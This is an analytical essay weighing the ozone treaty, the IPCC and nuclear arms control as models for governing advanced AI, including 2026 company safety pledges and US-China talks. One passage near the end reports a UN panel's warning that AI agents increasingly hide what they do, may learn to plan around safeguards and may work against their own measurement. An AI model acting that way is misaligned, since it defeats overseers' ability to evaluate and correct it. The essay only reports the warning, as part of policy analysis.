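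Of these conditions, the availability of substitutes is the one advanced AI is furthest from meeting. Refrigerators work about as well with other coolants as with CFCs, whose damage to the ozone layer was a side effect of keeping food cold. In AI, the abilities that customers pay for, such as finding flaws in software and working for hours without supervision, are largely the same ones that make a system dangerous. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a ban on advanced AI development outside a single international body and cites the move from CFCs to hydrofluorocarbons as a precedent. It says most current AI work could continue. Systems that do one job, such as predicting the shape of proteins, might replace general systems for some uses, but nobody has shown that they could do so for most.

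A treaty might encourage companies to invent safer systems, as the Montreal Protocol encouraged research on CFC substitutes. But in 1987 chemists already knew which compounds would probably work and mainly lacked cheap ways to make them. AI researchers do not know whether any method can make highly capable systems reliably safe.

The cost of restraint is also rising. CFCs brought in 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, while AI brings in nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026.

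### DuPont in 1986 and the laboratories in 2026

Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, and that Elon Musk of xAI backed Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

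Some evidence suggests that the companies were sincere. OpenAI asked for rules when its own agents were the strongest reason to have them. Anthropic made its commitment on evaluators without waiting for its rivals, even though people who watch a company's work every day may well find something embarrassing.

The companies also had commercial reasons. Compliance usually costs a small firm proportionately more than a large one, and an agreed pace would let the leading companies spend less on competing while keeping their positions. After the breach, OpenAI could expect Congress to consider new laws and had reason to help shape them. DuPont's Steed and the director of the industry alliance reasoned the same way in 1986. But DuPont also expected regulation to create a market for a more expensive product. AI companies have no such product, so they have less to gain from strict limits.

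In May 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate that a government agency license the most powerful AI systems, but two years later he told senators that requiring official approval before release would be disastrous. By September 2026 both the evidence of danger and the likelihood of regulation had increased, so, as with DuPont, the timing is not enough to tell which of them changed his position.

A better test would be rules that hurt the leaders more than their rivals, such as a limit on the largest training runs. Another would be how the companies treat an evaluator who publishes something damaging.

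### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The White House accord of 29 September commits the five developers and the chipmaker Nvidia to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the Associated Press and other outlets reported that it has no legal force. Like DuPont's 1975 pledge, the accord lets each company judge for itself whether it is complying.

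Four days earlier, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to talks that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. He also said they would keep competing (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The closest ozone parallel is the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which governments shared research but did not limit CFCs.

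Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. At the Asia-Pacific summit there the same day, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's statement is weak evidence of his beliefs, because a country trying to catch up in AI has good reason to want the leading country to slow down. Trump's beliefs are equally hard to infer from his statement, since a president who fully accepted the danger might still refuse rules that he thought China would break.

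Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This belief has therefore survived a change of American government, and seems to have broadened from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general. American support for domestic rules did not last. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had made developers report their safety tests to the government.

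The United States and China are still in dispute over chips. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen meeting brought no major breakthrough. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

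The Multilateral Fund paid for refrigerators that did less damage to the ozone layer, so donors' money served the agreement's purpose. An AI agreement could offer China the better access to American chips that it wants, but supplying them would speed up the development the agreement was meant to slow. In their call, the leaders ask for poorer countries to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, but they offer no money. Access alone may be enough while few of these countries could build a leading system.

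### Montreal and the IPCC as models for AI

Writers who want an AI treaty often cite the ozone agreement, and some simplify its history. *The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes its success to clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and economic help for developing countries. The last two fit the treaty's later success, but when countries signed it in 1987, scientists had not agreed on what caused the Antarctic hole. The Center for Humane Technology's podcast introduction, *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), says that all 198 UN member nations sent representatives to Montreal, but the UN has 193 members, and India did not attend. Almost every country eventually joined, after years of payments and trade restrictions, which an AI treaty modelled on the podcast's version would leave out. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, who advocates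 a treaty, is more careful and offers the CFC ban only as evidence that states have done something similar "to some extent".

Other proposals draw on the scientific assessment bodies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Commission on Frontier AI, modeled partly on the IPCC and the ozone science panel. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, adapt the IPCC's process. It credits the IPCC with changing international practices in ways that materially improved the climate. The climate record supports a weaker claim, since most governments accept the IPCC's findings but still pledge emissions cuts that are too small.

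*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal website, disputes the comparison. It argues that most cooperation problems get easier as the damage becomes visible, whereas damage from AGI may come too late for anyone to learn from it. It also argues that the reward for breaking an agreement is larger than in any earlier case. The first point gives climate policy too much credit, since emissions are still near their peak despite visible damage. It also doesn't fit the ozone case, where governments agreed to halve CFCs before anyone had shown that ozone was thinning over inhabited regions. The second point is stronger because it explains why a government might refuse to stop developing AGI even if it believed the danger was real.

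AI is also harder to measure than the atmosphere because people or the AI systems themselves may work against the measurement, whereas chlorine behaved the same whether or not it was being observed. The UN panel warns that AI agents are getting better at hiding what they do and may learn to plan around safeguards. People who want to misuse AI can also read a published assessment and look for weaknesses in it.

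Slowness is a good reason not to copy the IPCC, whose last assessments took over six years each, but a weaker reason to reject assessment in general. The Ozone Trends Panel reported in about 17 months. The UN's AI panel published its brief roughly two months after the breach, though it had to release it unedited and covered only one incident.

Some writers prefer the comparison with nuclear weapons because it includes military advantage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that writers in this literature contrast the lack of international consensus on AI risks with the unified response to the bombing of Hiroshima. But governments that agreed about what the bomb could do still built more of them. The American plan for international control failed at the UN in 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later.
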